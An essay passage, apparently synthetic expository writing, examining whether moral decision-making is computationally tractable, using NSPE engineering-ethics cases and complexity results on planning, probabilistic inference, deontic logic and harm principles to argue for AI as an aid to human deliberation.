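# Is ethics too hard to compute? The limits of moral machines and the case for AI as an aid to human ethical deliberation

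## The claim and the concepts needed to judge it

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act on moral considerations, or reason with them. Computer scientists and philosophers work in the field, and they disagree about how far it can go. Some writers hold that moral problems involve so many options, unknown facts and conflicting values that no machine could compute the right answer. They conclude that machines should help people reason about ethics but not settle questions that arise between people.

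The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, publishes opinions on hard cases from engineering practice. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (Case 89-7), the owner of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building hires "Engineer A" to check its structure before a sale. The contract makes the report confidential, and the owner intends to sell without repairing anything. Engineer A finds the structure sound, but the owner reveals that the electrical and mechanical systems violate codes. Engineer A is neither an electrical nor a mechanical engineer, but he knows enough to see that the defects could injure the occupants. He tells the owner so, mentions the conversation briefly in his confidential report, and tells nobody else.

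This is a moral dilemma, a choice in which serious moral reasons support incompatible options. One section of the engineers' code of ethics bars engineers from disclosing a client's affairs without consent, and it contains no exception. Another makes public safety "paramount". To resolve the conflict, the Board relied on a third section, which permits disclosure where the law or the code itself requires it, and on an earlier case in which an engineer had gone along with a client's refusal to pay for an on-site safety supervisor. It concluded that Engineer A should have told the authorities.

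Small changes in the facts can reverse such a verdict. In NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety*, a lawyer defending a landlord against his tenants hires an engineer, who finds structural defects that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer tells the engineer to keep quiet because of the lawsuit, and he does. The Board again condemned the silence. But it recalled an older case in which it had favored confidentiality, after a home inspector sent a copy of a buyer's report listing only minor faults to the estate agents handling the sale.

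The argument about machines contains two claims about Engineer A. The impossibility claim is that no machine can compute what he ought to do. The assistance claim is that a machine should help him work it out and leave the choice to him. A reader can accept either claim without the other. A committee of engineers answered these cases in a few pages each, so anyone who makes the impossibility claim needs to explain exactly what they think a machine cannot do.

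### What "cannot be computed" can mean

People who say that ethics cannot be computed may mean any of three things. They may mean that a method exists but takes too many steps for anyone to wait for it to finish. They may mean that no algorithm exists, so more time would not help. Or they may mean that nobody has yet stated a well-defined problem for an algorithm to solve.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, but the literature conflates them. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, writes that moral reasoning is "computationally intractable" for machines that learn their principles from examples, and gives the halting problem as the reason. But "intractable" normally describes problems that an algorithm can solve, but too slowly to be practical. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so his argument does not show intractability in that sense.

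A salad bar example from *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) helps explain the vocabulary. Each ingredient has a taste value between −10 and +10. An easy method is to walk along the bar once and take everything with a positive value, which takes 1,000 looks for 1,000 ingredients. But this method would combine sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, which each score above 9 alone but −10 together.

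So the values have to be assigned to combinations of ingredients, which creates a new computational problem. A computational problem specifies precisely which inputs are permitted and what output each one requires. Here the input is a set of *n* ingredients and a function that assigns a taste value to every possible salad, and the output is the salad with the highest value. Imagining every salad and keeping the best is certain to succeed, but *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads (excluding the empty bowl), so each extra ingredient roughly doubles the number.

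| Ingredients | Possible salads | Time at one salad a second | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years | 1 second |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37 years |

(Stenseke's article gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients at a billion salads a second. That is a slip: the figure belongs to the slower taster.)

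Computer scientists count steps rather than seconds because a method takes the same number of steps on any machine. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is exponential if the input size is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. Faster hardware helps little against exponential growth. As the table shows, a taster a billion times as fast can handle only about 30 more ingredients in the same 34 to 37 years.

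The term NP-hard bears on whether there is a cleverer method than tasting everything. Suppose somebody claims that the bar contains a salad worth at least 50 points, and hands it over as proof. One taste checks the claim, even if finding that salad took years. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Stenseke classes the salad problem as NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this is unproven for the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP.

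Whether the problem counts as NP-hard depends on how the taste values are given. If they come as a complete list of a billion salads with their scores, one pass down the list finds the best salad, but the difficulty is now in the size of the input. The problem can be hard when a short description covers a vast number of combinations. If only single ingredients and pairs affect the taste, 465 numbers completely describe a bar of 30 ingredients, yet finding the best salad is still NP-hard as the number of ingredients grows.

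Engineer A's situation is a small example of this. If he has ten steps that he can take or leave, such as writing to the buyer, calling the building department or refusing his fee, he has 1,024 possible combinations, including doing nothing. The steps' effects also interact, since a letter to the tenants has a different effect once the city already knows. Stenseke's results about outcomes start from this kind of growth in the number of combinations.

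Complexity results of this sort usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. A particular salad bar may be easy if, say, the staff have set out ready-made combinations in order of taste. The results also usually concern exact answers. In the preprint of his paper, Stenseke (2023) points out that many problems that are intractable to solve exactly have polynomial-time methods that come provably close to the best solution. He still mostly analyses exact solutions, partly because he thinks the moral ideal requires them.

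Undecidability is a different obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer for every input, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary computer program, whether the program eventually stops. His proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a programmer can still see that many individual programs stop.

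Stenseke finds both intractable and undecidable problems in ethics and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion depends on the word "perfect", because none of the problems he lists rules out a machine that usually does well, or nearly as well as possible.

### Moral theories and the problems they pose

We can count the steps needed to solve a problem only once its input and output are defined, and nobody has defined them for the instruction "do what is moral". Stenseke concedes that it is hard to see how to put so broad a task into the form that complexity theory needs, since a solution would amount to a general-purpose procedure for every moral dilemma. He therefore analyses specific problems as a particular normative theory frames them. A normative theory is a general account of what makes acts right, and three families of theory dominate the field.

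According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on its results. A consequentialist in Engineer A's place would compare the injuries that a warning might prevent with the damage to the owner and to clients' trust in engineers.

According to deontology, an act is right if it conforms to moral duties and rules. Engineer A has a duty to keep confidences and a duty to protect the public, and a deontologist has to work out which duty takes priority.

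Virtue ethics begins with character, and the right act is roughly what a person with virtues such as justice and courage would do. A virtue ethicist might think Engineer A lacked courage because he went along with his client so easily.

Some ethicists, called particularists, accept none of the three as a universal theory. According to *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), they treat every theory as a rule of thumb and judge case by case. If they are right, it is doubtful that any fixed specification covers all cases.

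Even a precise moral theory need not require people to calculate. Ord (2005) examines a reply that many consequentialists give to the complaint that their theory requires endless arithmetic. They say that consequentialism supplies a standard for judging acts and leaves people to decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, which might involve hardly any calculation. If they are right, a proof that nobody can calculate the best act in time would not refute consequentialism. Nor would it settle whether a machine could do well by the consequentialist standard using rules of thumb that need little computation.

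A complexity result in ethics is therefore conditional. It gives the number of steps needed to find the right act, if the right act is the one a particular theory picks out and if a particular specification captures that theory. Stenseke argues that the broader tasks inherit the difficulty, because an agent who follows a theory in general must be able to apply it to particular problems. That seems correct for an agent committed to one theory, but it doesn't settle which theory to follow.

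He sees this himself in discussing the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to save five people by an act that kills one. He notes that the difficulty lies in resolving the conflict between a theory based on outcomes and one based on the act itself, not in the problem as specified. Engineer A's case is similar. The hard part was deciding that safety outranks confidentiality, and counting steps does not measure that difficulty. Once the Board had decided, the remaining inference was a couple of lines long.

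### Assistants and deciders

The assistance claim depends on a distinction between moral assistants and moral deciders. A moral assistant is a system that supplies information, comparisons, questions or advice while a person makes the decision, whereas a moral decider's output settles what happens without a person's judgement. Researchers in machine ethics have worked on both. Zhong and colleagues find that the field's goals include picking the most ethical choice in a situation, advising people and imitating the way people decide.

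The same program, running the same computation, can be either an assistant or a decider. If it displays "notify the building department" and Engineer A thinks it over, it is an assistant. If his firm has set it up to send the notice automatically, it is a decider.

The assistance claim does not follow directly from the impossibility claim. An assistant that recommends the single best act must first find it, which takes as many steps as it would for a machine that makes the decision itself, so any computational limit on this search applies to both. An assistant avoids the limit only if it has an easier task, such as retrieving the earlier case about the site supervisor, pointing out the exception in the disclosure rule, or asking whether anyone has warned the tenants.

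Others set the limits of moral machines by subject matter. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson want explicit principles, agreed among ethicists, to guide autonomous machines, and they would keep machines from making decisions where ethicists don't agree. They are fairly optimistic about reaching consensus because they think people will agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. Engineer A's problem is about how people should treat one another, so on their view disagreement, rather than running time, is a reason for caution about automating it.

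### Where the claim comes from

The attempt to measure ethics with complexity theory is about twenty years old. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, stated the condition an act must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and asked how long each condition takes to check. Hedonism's took the least computation, and the other two fell into equivalent complexity classes. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, made a broader, less formal case that machine ethics has several inherent limits as a way to secure good social outcomes.

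Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) then moved from single acts to whole plans of action, and the results changed. According to Stenseke and Balkenius's *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Reynolds had found that consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in the worst case. Lindner and colleagues later found that two deontological tests take linear time, while utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Stenseke and Balkenius take the conflict as a sign of how poorly anyone understands the subject. Reynolds and Lindner's group also specified different problems, so there was no reason to expect the same answer.

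Stenseke's long paper, published as a preprint in 2023 and a journal article in 2024, is the fullest treatment so far. Stenseke still supports developing moral machines, although the paper's conclusion is easy to read as a case for giving up on them. In his doctoral thesis he argues that engineers should develop them "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate. Awad, Levine and colleagues go further in *Computational ethics* (2022) and propose a research programme to put ethics into algorithmic terms.

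People often oppose moral machines for reasons that have nothing to do with complexity theory and that a faster algorithm would not address. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Complexity of Ethics*, Kirchschlaeger (2024) argues against the possibility of "ethical" machines because ethics is complex in the everyday sense, with a richness that he thinks technologists overlook. Sparrow bases his objection in *Why machines cannot be moral* on moral authority.

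The idea of the machine as helper has a separate origin. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2006) asked how machines could support people in ethical reasoning or, more ambitiously, replace them. He had already built programs to support people, including SIROCCO, which retrieves past engineering cases and the principles relevant to them. The 2011 book-chapter version opens with three difficulties: ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction, philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and people's moral premises are varied, poorly understood and often tied to religion. McLaren worried that nobody could state the problem well enough to give it to a machine, and he did not list exponential growth among the difficulties.

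## The cost of finding the best outcome

Stenseke starts with consequentialism, which is where exponential growth enters his argument. To simplify the problem, he gives his imaginary agent an oracle, a device that gives the value of any act's outcome in one step, so the agent never has to predict anything. This separates the computation needed to compare outcomes from the computation needed to predict them.

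Suppose the agent will perform exactly one of *n* possible acts. It asks the oracle about each act in turn and records the best so far. Stenseke counts 3 + 5*n* machine steps for this, so the number of steps grows linearly with *n*, and ten acts take 53 steps. The agent must ask about all *n* acts, because any act it skipped might have been the best.

Having several kinds of value changes little. If the agent scores each act for pleasure, fairness and trust and adds up the scores, it asks three questions per act instead of one. (Adding them assumes that fairness and pleasure share a scale, which is a moral assumption that no step count can test.)

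### Counting plans

But Engineer A can do more than one thing, such as writing to the tenants and calling the city. Stenseke therefore has the oracle assign a value to each plan, where a plan is any non-empty set of distinct acts.

If a plan may contain at most two acts, there are *n* single acts and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 plans. Order can matter too, since telling the owner before telling the city gives him a chance to repair the wiring or hide it. Each pair then counts twice, and the total rises to *n*². Stenseke gives *n*(*n* − 1), which leaves out the single acts, but the growth is quadratic either way, and a computer can handle it easily.

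The number of plans becomes a problem when plans can have any length. If order doesn't matter, *n* acts make 2ⁿ − 1 plans, as with the salads. If order matters, each sequence of acts is a separate plan. Four acts make 4 sequences of one act, 4 × 3 = 12 of two, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of three and another 24 of four, or 64 in all. For *n* acts the total is *e* × *n*! rounded down, minus 1, where *e* is about 2.718 and *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

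| Possible acts | Up to two acts, any order | Up to two acts, order matters | Any length, any order | Any length, order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, an agent with 20 possible acts would need about a thousandth of a second to check every unordered plan and about 210 years to check every ordered one. Stenseke admits that four acts pose no practical problem, but he also points out that the setup leaves out a lot, since the agent cannot repeat an act and the world does not change while it computes.

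### Where the difficulty comes from

The best plan can be easy to find even when there are a huge number of plans. If a plan's value is the sum of the values of its acts, the easy method from the salad bar, taking everything with a positive value, gives the best plan. With 20 acts, that means checking 20 values instead of comparing about a million plans. Stenseke's exponential result needs the further assumption that acts interact.

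Interactions between pairs of acts are enough to make the best outcome hard to find. For example, a relief coordinator might choose a team of any size from 40 volunteers. Each volunteer does one unit of good, but each feuding pair on the team does two units of harm. Dropping one member of a feuding pair always raises the total, so the best team is the largest one with no feuds. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. But if pairs of acts can only reinforce each other, a standard network-flow method finds the best plan in polynomial time, even when some acts do harm on their own.

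In the most extreme case, the plans' values follow no pattern. If the agent has asked the oracle about every plan except one, that plan may still be the best, because the earlier answers give no information about its value. So the agent has to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 plans. This argument does not depend on the conjecture that P differs from NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

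Stenseke calls the salad problem NP-hard because he considers it an optimisation version of "subset sum", and he treats the planning problem as its analogue. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. A trustee faces it if she has to spend exactly £10,000 on grants of fixed sizes and every pound over or under counts as a loss. Her problem is a special case of choosing the best plan, so choosing the best plan in general is at least as hard. This reasoning works if the agent has a short description of the values, as the trustee does. If the agent can learn the values only by asking an oracle, NP-hardness understates the difficulty, because the agent would need to ask just as many questions even if P equalled NP.

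So the unconditional result applies to a world in which the value of one plan gives no clue to the value of any other. Engineer A's situation is different because his letters and phone calls have effects through causes he can describe, and such a description can allow shortcuts. Whether good enough shortcuts exist depends on the kind of interaction and on a widely believed but unproven conjecture.

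Structure also helps with ordered plans. Suppose an act's contribution depends on which acts came before it, but not on their order. The agent can then find the best order for every pair of acts, use those results to find the best order for every set of three, and so on. For 20 acts, this takes about 10.5 million steps instead of 6.6 × 10¹⁸, which cuts the time from 210 years to a fraction of a second. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of acts.

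Finding the best outcome can be hard even when values simply add up, if the agent does not know which outcomes it can bring about. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) scores each fact about the final state of the world and adds up the scores. In its version of the trolley problem, pulling the lever leaves five people alive (+5) and one dead (−1), which totals 4. Doing nothing scores −4. Under the paper's utilitarian principle, a plan is permissible if the agent could not have reached a state with a higher score.

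Adding up the good in a state takes almost no time, but finding out which states can be reached can take a lot. To prove this, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning puzzle and attach two rewards to it. One unit of good is available without solving the puzzle, and a second is available only after solving it. A utilitarian may choose a plan that collects just the first unit only if the puzzle has no solution, so anyone who can check whether that plan is permissible can also tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

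That question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. This is partly because a solution can be too long to write out. The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, can be written in their format, and with *n* disks it needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

### Predicting what an act will do

Without the oracle, the agent has to work with probabilities, and it also needs a rule about risk. One act in Stenseke's examples has a 20% chance of an outcome worth −2 and an 80% chance of one worth 4, so its expected value is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8. An agent that maximises expected value would choose this act over one that is certain to yield 2. An agent that chooses the act with the best worst case would take the certain 2. Both rules need about the same number of steps, so complexity theory gives no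 reason to choose between them, even though they are very different morally.

A common tool for working out the probabilities is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects and each variable has a small table of its probabilities given those causes. In an invented example for Engineer A's building, there is an 80% chance that the owner makes repairs if Engineer A tells the city, and a 10% chance if he keeps quiet. The chance of a fire is 1% with repairs and 10% without. A fire injures somebody half the time.

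He finds the chance of injury by working along the arrows. If he speaks, the chance of a fire is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 2.8%, and the chance of injury is half that, 1.4%. If he keeps quiet, the chance of a fire is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 9.1%, so the chance of injury is 4.55%. Because the variables form a chain, he can deal with each one and then forget it. With *n* variables of *v* possible values each, the work grows as *n* × *v*², which is polynomial.

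Stenseke draws a bigger network for a trolley problem, with eight yes-or-no variables: whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two operators are at work, whether they feel stressed, whether a trolley has run away, whether somebody pulls the lever, whether the trolley is heading for the five people, and whether it is heading for the one. A table covering every combination would need 255 probabilities, while his network needs 22.

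Simplifying the network has risks, as Stenseke's own example happens to show. In his formula, a collision depends directly on the lever but not on whether there is a runaway trolley. If nobody touches the lever, the formula therefore gives the same chance of a collision whether or not a trolley has run away. The network seems to be missing an arrow from the runaway trolley to the collision. Stenseke himself notes that a network simple enough to compute with is not guaranteed to capture the real causes.

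When many causes feed into many effects, the agent can no longer deal with variables one at a time. Stenseke cites Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and Roth's stronger 1996 result that it is #P-complete. Solving an NP problem means determining whether a solution exists, while solving a #P problem means counting how many there are.

Computing a probability can amount to counting combinations. Suppose that each of two smoke alarms is equally likely to work or to be broken, and a tenant is equally likely to be asleep or awake. A fire injures him if he is asleep and at least one alarm is broken. Of the eight equally likely combinations, three lead to injury, so the probability is 3/8, and multiplying it by eight gives back the count. A network can encode any logical condition on any number of such variables in the same way, so exact inference is at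 least as hard as counting the combinations that satisfy an arbitrary condition. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

Even a rough estimate of the probability can be NP-hard to compute. A method that always came within a factor of two of the true probability would have to return zero when that probability was zero, and a positive number otherwise. It would therefore show whether any combination satisfies the condition, which is already an NP-hard question. Stenseke reports the general result from Dagum and Luby (1993) that approximate inference is NP-hard. Finding the most likely combination of hidden causes behind an event, as investigators try to do after a fire, is also NP-hard.

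These results are less damaging for a consequentialist than they look, because the agent mostly needs to reason forwards from an act to its effects. It can fix the act, simulate the network about 18,500 times and count the runs that end in injury. The share of such runs will be within one percentage point of the network's true probability at least 95% of the time, however large the network is. Simulation fails for a one-in-a-million harm, which may never turn up in the runs. It also fails when the agent has to reason back from rare evidence, because hardly any runs will match that evidence. Dagum and Luby later found a polynomial-time approximation for networks whose tables contain no probabilities close to zero, but in ethics people are often worried about improbable disasters.

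### Acting on partial information

So far the agent has made only one decision. Suppose Engineer A monitors the building, and each month he can wait, inspect or report. He can see only whether an electrician's van is parked outside, not whether the owner is fixing the wiring, and the van might be there for another job.

Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The agent cannot directly see what state the world is in. Each act changes the state with known probabilities, earns a reward and produces an observation. The agent keeps a running estimate of how likely each state is. Its plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations, so the number of plans grows rapidly with the number of months. For one month, Engineer A has 3 plans. For two months, he needs a first act and then an act for each of the two things he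 might observe, which makes 3³ = 27 plans. Three months give 2,187 plans, four give 14,348,907, and five give about 6 × 10¹⁴.

Finding the best plan over a finite period is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't see the full state, according to results by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) that Stenseke cites. The hidden state is what makes the problem this hard. If Engineer A could see the wiring and had a complete list of its possible states, he could find the best plan in polynomial time by starting from the last month, finding the best act for each state, and working backwards. Fully visible finite problems are intractable only when a short description stands for a vast number of states, although Stenseke writes that finite problems are generally intractable whether or not the agent sees the state.

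If there is no final month, the problem becomes undecidable, as Madani and colleagues showed in 2003. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent observes nothing. A plan is then just a sequence of acts, and the question is whether any sequence, of any length, gives the agent a better than even chance of success. The agent can test every one-act sequence, then every two-act sequence, and so on. If a good sequence exists, the search will find it. If none exists, the search will go on forever, and no algorithm can determine in every such case that it should stop.

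This result holds only if the future is endless. An agent that cares about the building only until its demolition faces a finite problem. An agent that discounts the future faces a nearly finite one: if each month counts for 90% of the month before, everything after the 44th month carries less than 1% of the total weight. Consequentialists who think a later injury is as bad as an earlier one can't discount the future this way. They struggle with the distant future as much because they lack information as because they lack algorithms.

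An agent with neither an oracle nor a model of causes can still learn by trial and error. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated this with ten situations, giving each available act a random value between −40 and +40. One program tried every act before settling on the best. Another repeated any act that had turned out well enough, which was much faster but gave worse results. A third also tried every act, then stored the best one for each situation as a rule of the form "in this situation, do that". It reached the same values as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

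The rules work because the same ten situations keep recurring unchanged, which is a strong assumption about moral life. The thorough program learns that an act is worth −40 by performing it. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend that strategy only where no act has devastating consequences, which rules it out for Engineer A's building.

### Are outcomes costlier than rules?

Following rules may take as much computation as working out outcomes. In an early analysis, Reynolds rated consequentialism and deontology as equally demanding to compute, and only hedonism, on which pleasure makes an act good, as less demanding. He wanted to build these positions into actual systems, and he argued that computers need not be ethical in the way that people are.

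Hedonism's computational advantage can't come just from tracking a single value. Leaving out fairness and trust removes only two questions per act, far too few to reduce a problem from exponential to polynomial time. A gap that large must come from how many combinations or later effects each theory requires the agent to examine, so it reflects how someone chose to formalize the theory. A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure for all time has as much to compute as any other consequentialist.

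The amount of computation that deontology requires varies in the same way. In the model that Lindner and colleagues use, every act is already labeled good, neutral or bad in itself, so the deontologist only has to check the plan for bad acts. This takes linear time, as did the consequentialist's search when an oracle supplied the value of each act. But somebody still has to produce the labels. Engineer A's code of ethics did not label telling the city about the wiring as permitted or forbidden, so the Board had to work that out.

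## Following moral rules, written or learned

A machine that follows rules seems to avoid the computation that prediction requires. If the rule is "do not disclose a client's affairs", the machine doesn't have to work out whether a fire will break out. Many engineers have found this attractive. Stenseke cites a survey in which 22 of 50 machine-ethics systems used some element of deontology. How much computation a rule saves depends on how hard it is to tell whether an act breaks it.

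### Lists of forbidden acts

A list of forbidden acts is the kind of rule that takes the least computation to check. If a firm forbids 100 specific acts and a robot's plan contains 30 acts, a program needs at most 3,000 comparisons to check the plan. Doubling the length of the plan doubles that maximum.

The deontological test that Lindner and colleagues found so quick works this way. In their model of a second trolley case, a bystander can save five people by pushing a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. They labeled pushing as bad in itself, with a value of −1, so the plan fails the test. In the original case, they labeled pulling the lever as neutral, so the plan passes, although one person dies in both cases.

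A table that pairs every situation with an act is even faster. The machine finds the situation and performs the act next to it, which need not take longer as the table grows, though a larger table needs more memory. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a situation, the table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, and somebody has to fill them in. Stenseke adds that the machine must recognize the situation correctly, and that the stored act must be right every time the situation occurs.

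Stenseke and Balkenius got their twentyfold saving in time from stored rules of this kind. They ran each of their three programs for 300 decisions and counted every step as one unit of time. All three began to settle on their long-run averages after about 100 decisions. From then on, whenever a situation came up again, the thorough program without stored rules reread the recorded value of every act, while the rule-storing program looked up a single act.

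This experiment compares looking up an answer with working it out again. It doesn't compare deontology with consequentialism, because none of the programs started from a moral rule. The stored rules were records of which act had produced the best outcome, and a consequentialist has good reason to keep such records.

Stored rules can go out of date. Suppose an engineer has learned from one landlord that warnings are useless and that only the city gets results. That rule would be wrong for a new landlord who makes repairs as soon as he hears of a fault. Stenseke uses "optimistic conservatism" to mean the hope that an established rule is still a good one. Checking whether it is means comparing the rule with its alternatives, which requires some of the computation that the rule saved.

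### Rules in logical form

Most codes of conduct contain conditions and exceptions, and several rules can apply at once. Suppose Engineer A can warn the owner, warn the tenants and tell the city, in any combination, and that he has three rules. He must warn the tenants or tell the city. If he tells the city, he must also warn the owner. He must not warn both the owner and the tenants. Any one plan is easy to check against these rules. To find a plan that satisfies all three, he could try all eight combinations. Two would work. He could warn only the tenants, or he could tell the city and warn the owner.

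This is an example of the satisfiability problem for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. But if every rule concerns at most two acts, as in this example, there is a polynomial-time method. The problem becomes NP-complete once rules can link three acts, as in "if you tell the city and refuse your fee, you must warn the tenants".

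Even then, NP-completeness describes the worst case. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on problems with many thousands of variables, and a professional code with a few dozen provisions is much smaller.

A rule such as "warn everyone whom the danger threatens" needs first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it is logically valid (Turing's proof used the halting problem). Satisfiability is undecidable for the same reason. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from a set of rules, but it may never end if the conclusion doesn't follow.

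Undecidability is a minor obstacle for Engineer A. If the building has 40 known tenants, a program can replace "every tenant" with their names and turn the rule into a long propositional one. Undecidability becomes a threat when the number of people or things the rules cover has no known limit.

Deontic logics add symbols for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that". On one common reading, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal version of the world. Stenseke reports that deciding whether a statement is valid in such logics is often PSPACE-complete. But checking whether a statement holds in one fully described model takes only linear time. An ethics committee checking whether its code could ever contradict itself faces the harder problem, while a machine working out what the code requires in one fully described building faces something closer to the easier one.

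Logicians also disagree about how deontic logic should work. An argument is normally valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but commands don't seem to be true or false. Yet, as Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out in 1937, people readily infer "love your neighbor" from "love your neighbor as yourself" and "love yourself".

One response is to treat a norm as a pair, with a fact as input and an obligation as output. Stenseke reports that reasoning with such pairs is still NP-hard or co-NP-hard. He also describes a tractable deontic logic by Governatori and colleagues, but its obligations apply only to simple facts and their negations, so it can express "you must warn the tenants" but not "you must warn the tenants or tell the city".

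Undecidability arises again when a logic describes who brings things about. Some deontic logics are built on STIT, short for "seeing to it that", which is a logic of agency. STIT can express claims such as "the engineer and the owner together kept the tenants uninformed" and "the engineer could have prevented the injury", which matter when people assign responsibility.

*STIT is dangerously undecidable* (Schwarzentruber and Semmling, 2014) compares small fragments of this logic. One fragment allows users to deny claims about what is possible. Another allows them to deny, inside such a claim, that a group brings something about. Satisfiability is NP-complete in both if the number of agents is fixed. A language that allows both kinds of denial is undecidable if there are more than three agents, and so is any deontic logic that contains it. Designers can avoid this problem by using one of the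 smaller fragments, but then the machine can't express some claims about responsibility.

### What the words cover

A program can't apply any of these logics to a case until someone specifies what words like "harm" and "deception" cover. Lindner and colleagues, who had to do this for "harm", started from the idea that an act causes harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

Testing one act at a time can miss the cause of a harm. Suppose a caretaker disconnects the fire alarm and locks the only exit, and either act alone would have trapped a sleeping tenant. If he had skipped only one, the tenant would still have died, so neither act seems to have caused the death. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider every way of leaving out part of a plan. Their do-no-harm principle forbids the plan if any of these omissions would have prevented a harm.

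A plan of 20 acts has 1,048,575 such omissions. One omission that saves the tenant is enough to condemn the plan, but a program has to rule out all of them to clear it. According to Stenseke, Lindner's group found that principles based on avoiding harm are co-NP-complete. Co-NP-complete problems are the counterpart of NP-complete ones, with a quickly checkable proof when the answer is no instead of yes. Checking a plan against "do no harm" can therefore take far more computation than checking it against a list of 100 forbidden acts.

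Different principles about harm also give different verdicts on the same trolley cases:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform no act that is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Reach the best available outcome | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Cause no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Cause no harm and allow none that you could prevent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

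The last principle is Lindner and colleagues' version of the novelist Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, and it leaves the bystander with no permissible option. Under the third, a machine can always comply by doing nothing, but a robot that did nothing would be very safe and also useless. Stenseke also points out that "do not harm others" is much easier to translate for some machines than for others. For a self-driving car, it largely means avoiding collisions. A social robot in a classroom could harm children in countless ways, many of them hard to list in advance.

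"Deception" is just as hard to define. Engineer A did not deceive the buyer by keeping quiet about the wiring if deception requires a false statement, but he probably did if it includes leaving someone with a false belief that you could easily correct. Two programs with the same logic and the same facts could therefore give different answers because their designers chose different definitions.

Human societies cope with vague rules partly by employing people to interpret them. Stenseke notes that many legislatures deliberately write vague laws and leave courts to work out what they mean as new cases arise. The law can look simple to follow because judges and lawyers do the difficult work of interpreting it.

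Words like "generous" and "selfish" raise a further problem because they both describe and judge behavior. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two. If nobody can, a machine can't determine from neutral facts alone when such words apply.

A moral language could be decidable even if people disagree about what moral terms mean, though Stenseke suggests otherwise. Two people may define "deception" differently, and a program might be able to apply either definition instantly. They would still have to choose between the definitions, and more computing time wouldn't help them choose.

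### Rules that depend on other people

The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", avoids the need for a long list of duties. Stenseke analyses three versions of it. In the simplest, the agent checks each possible act against its own preferences, so *n* acts and *p* preferences take about *n* × *p* checks. This takes little computation, but it gives absurd answers. Kant objected that a judge following this rule could never send a criminal to prison, because the judge would not want to go there himself.

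The second version uses the preferences of everyone affected. Checking two acts against five preferences for each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion checks, which a computer doing a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds. The difficulty is finding out what all those people want.

The third version covers an agent's general way of treating people, including how it applies the Golden Rule. Stenseke doubts that anyone could count its steps without a computational description of an adult human.

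Kant's principle was to act only on rules that you could will everyone to follow. Stenseke connects such principles with game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium that also benefited everyone would be attractive as a moral code, since people would have no selfish reason to break it.

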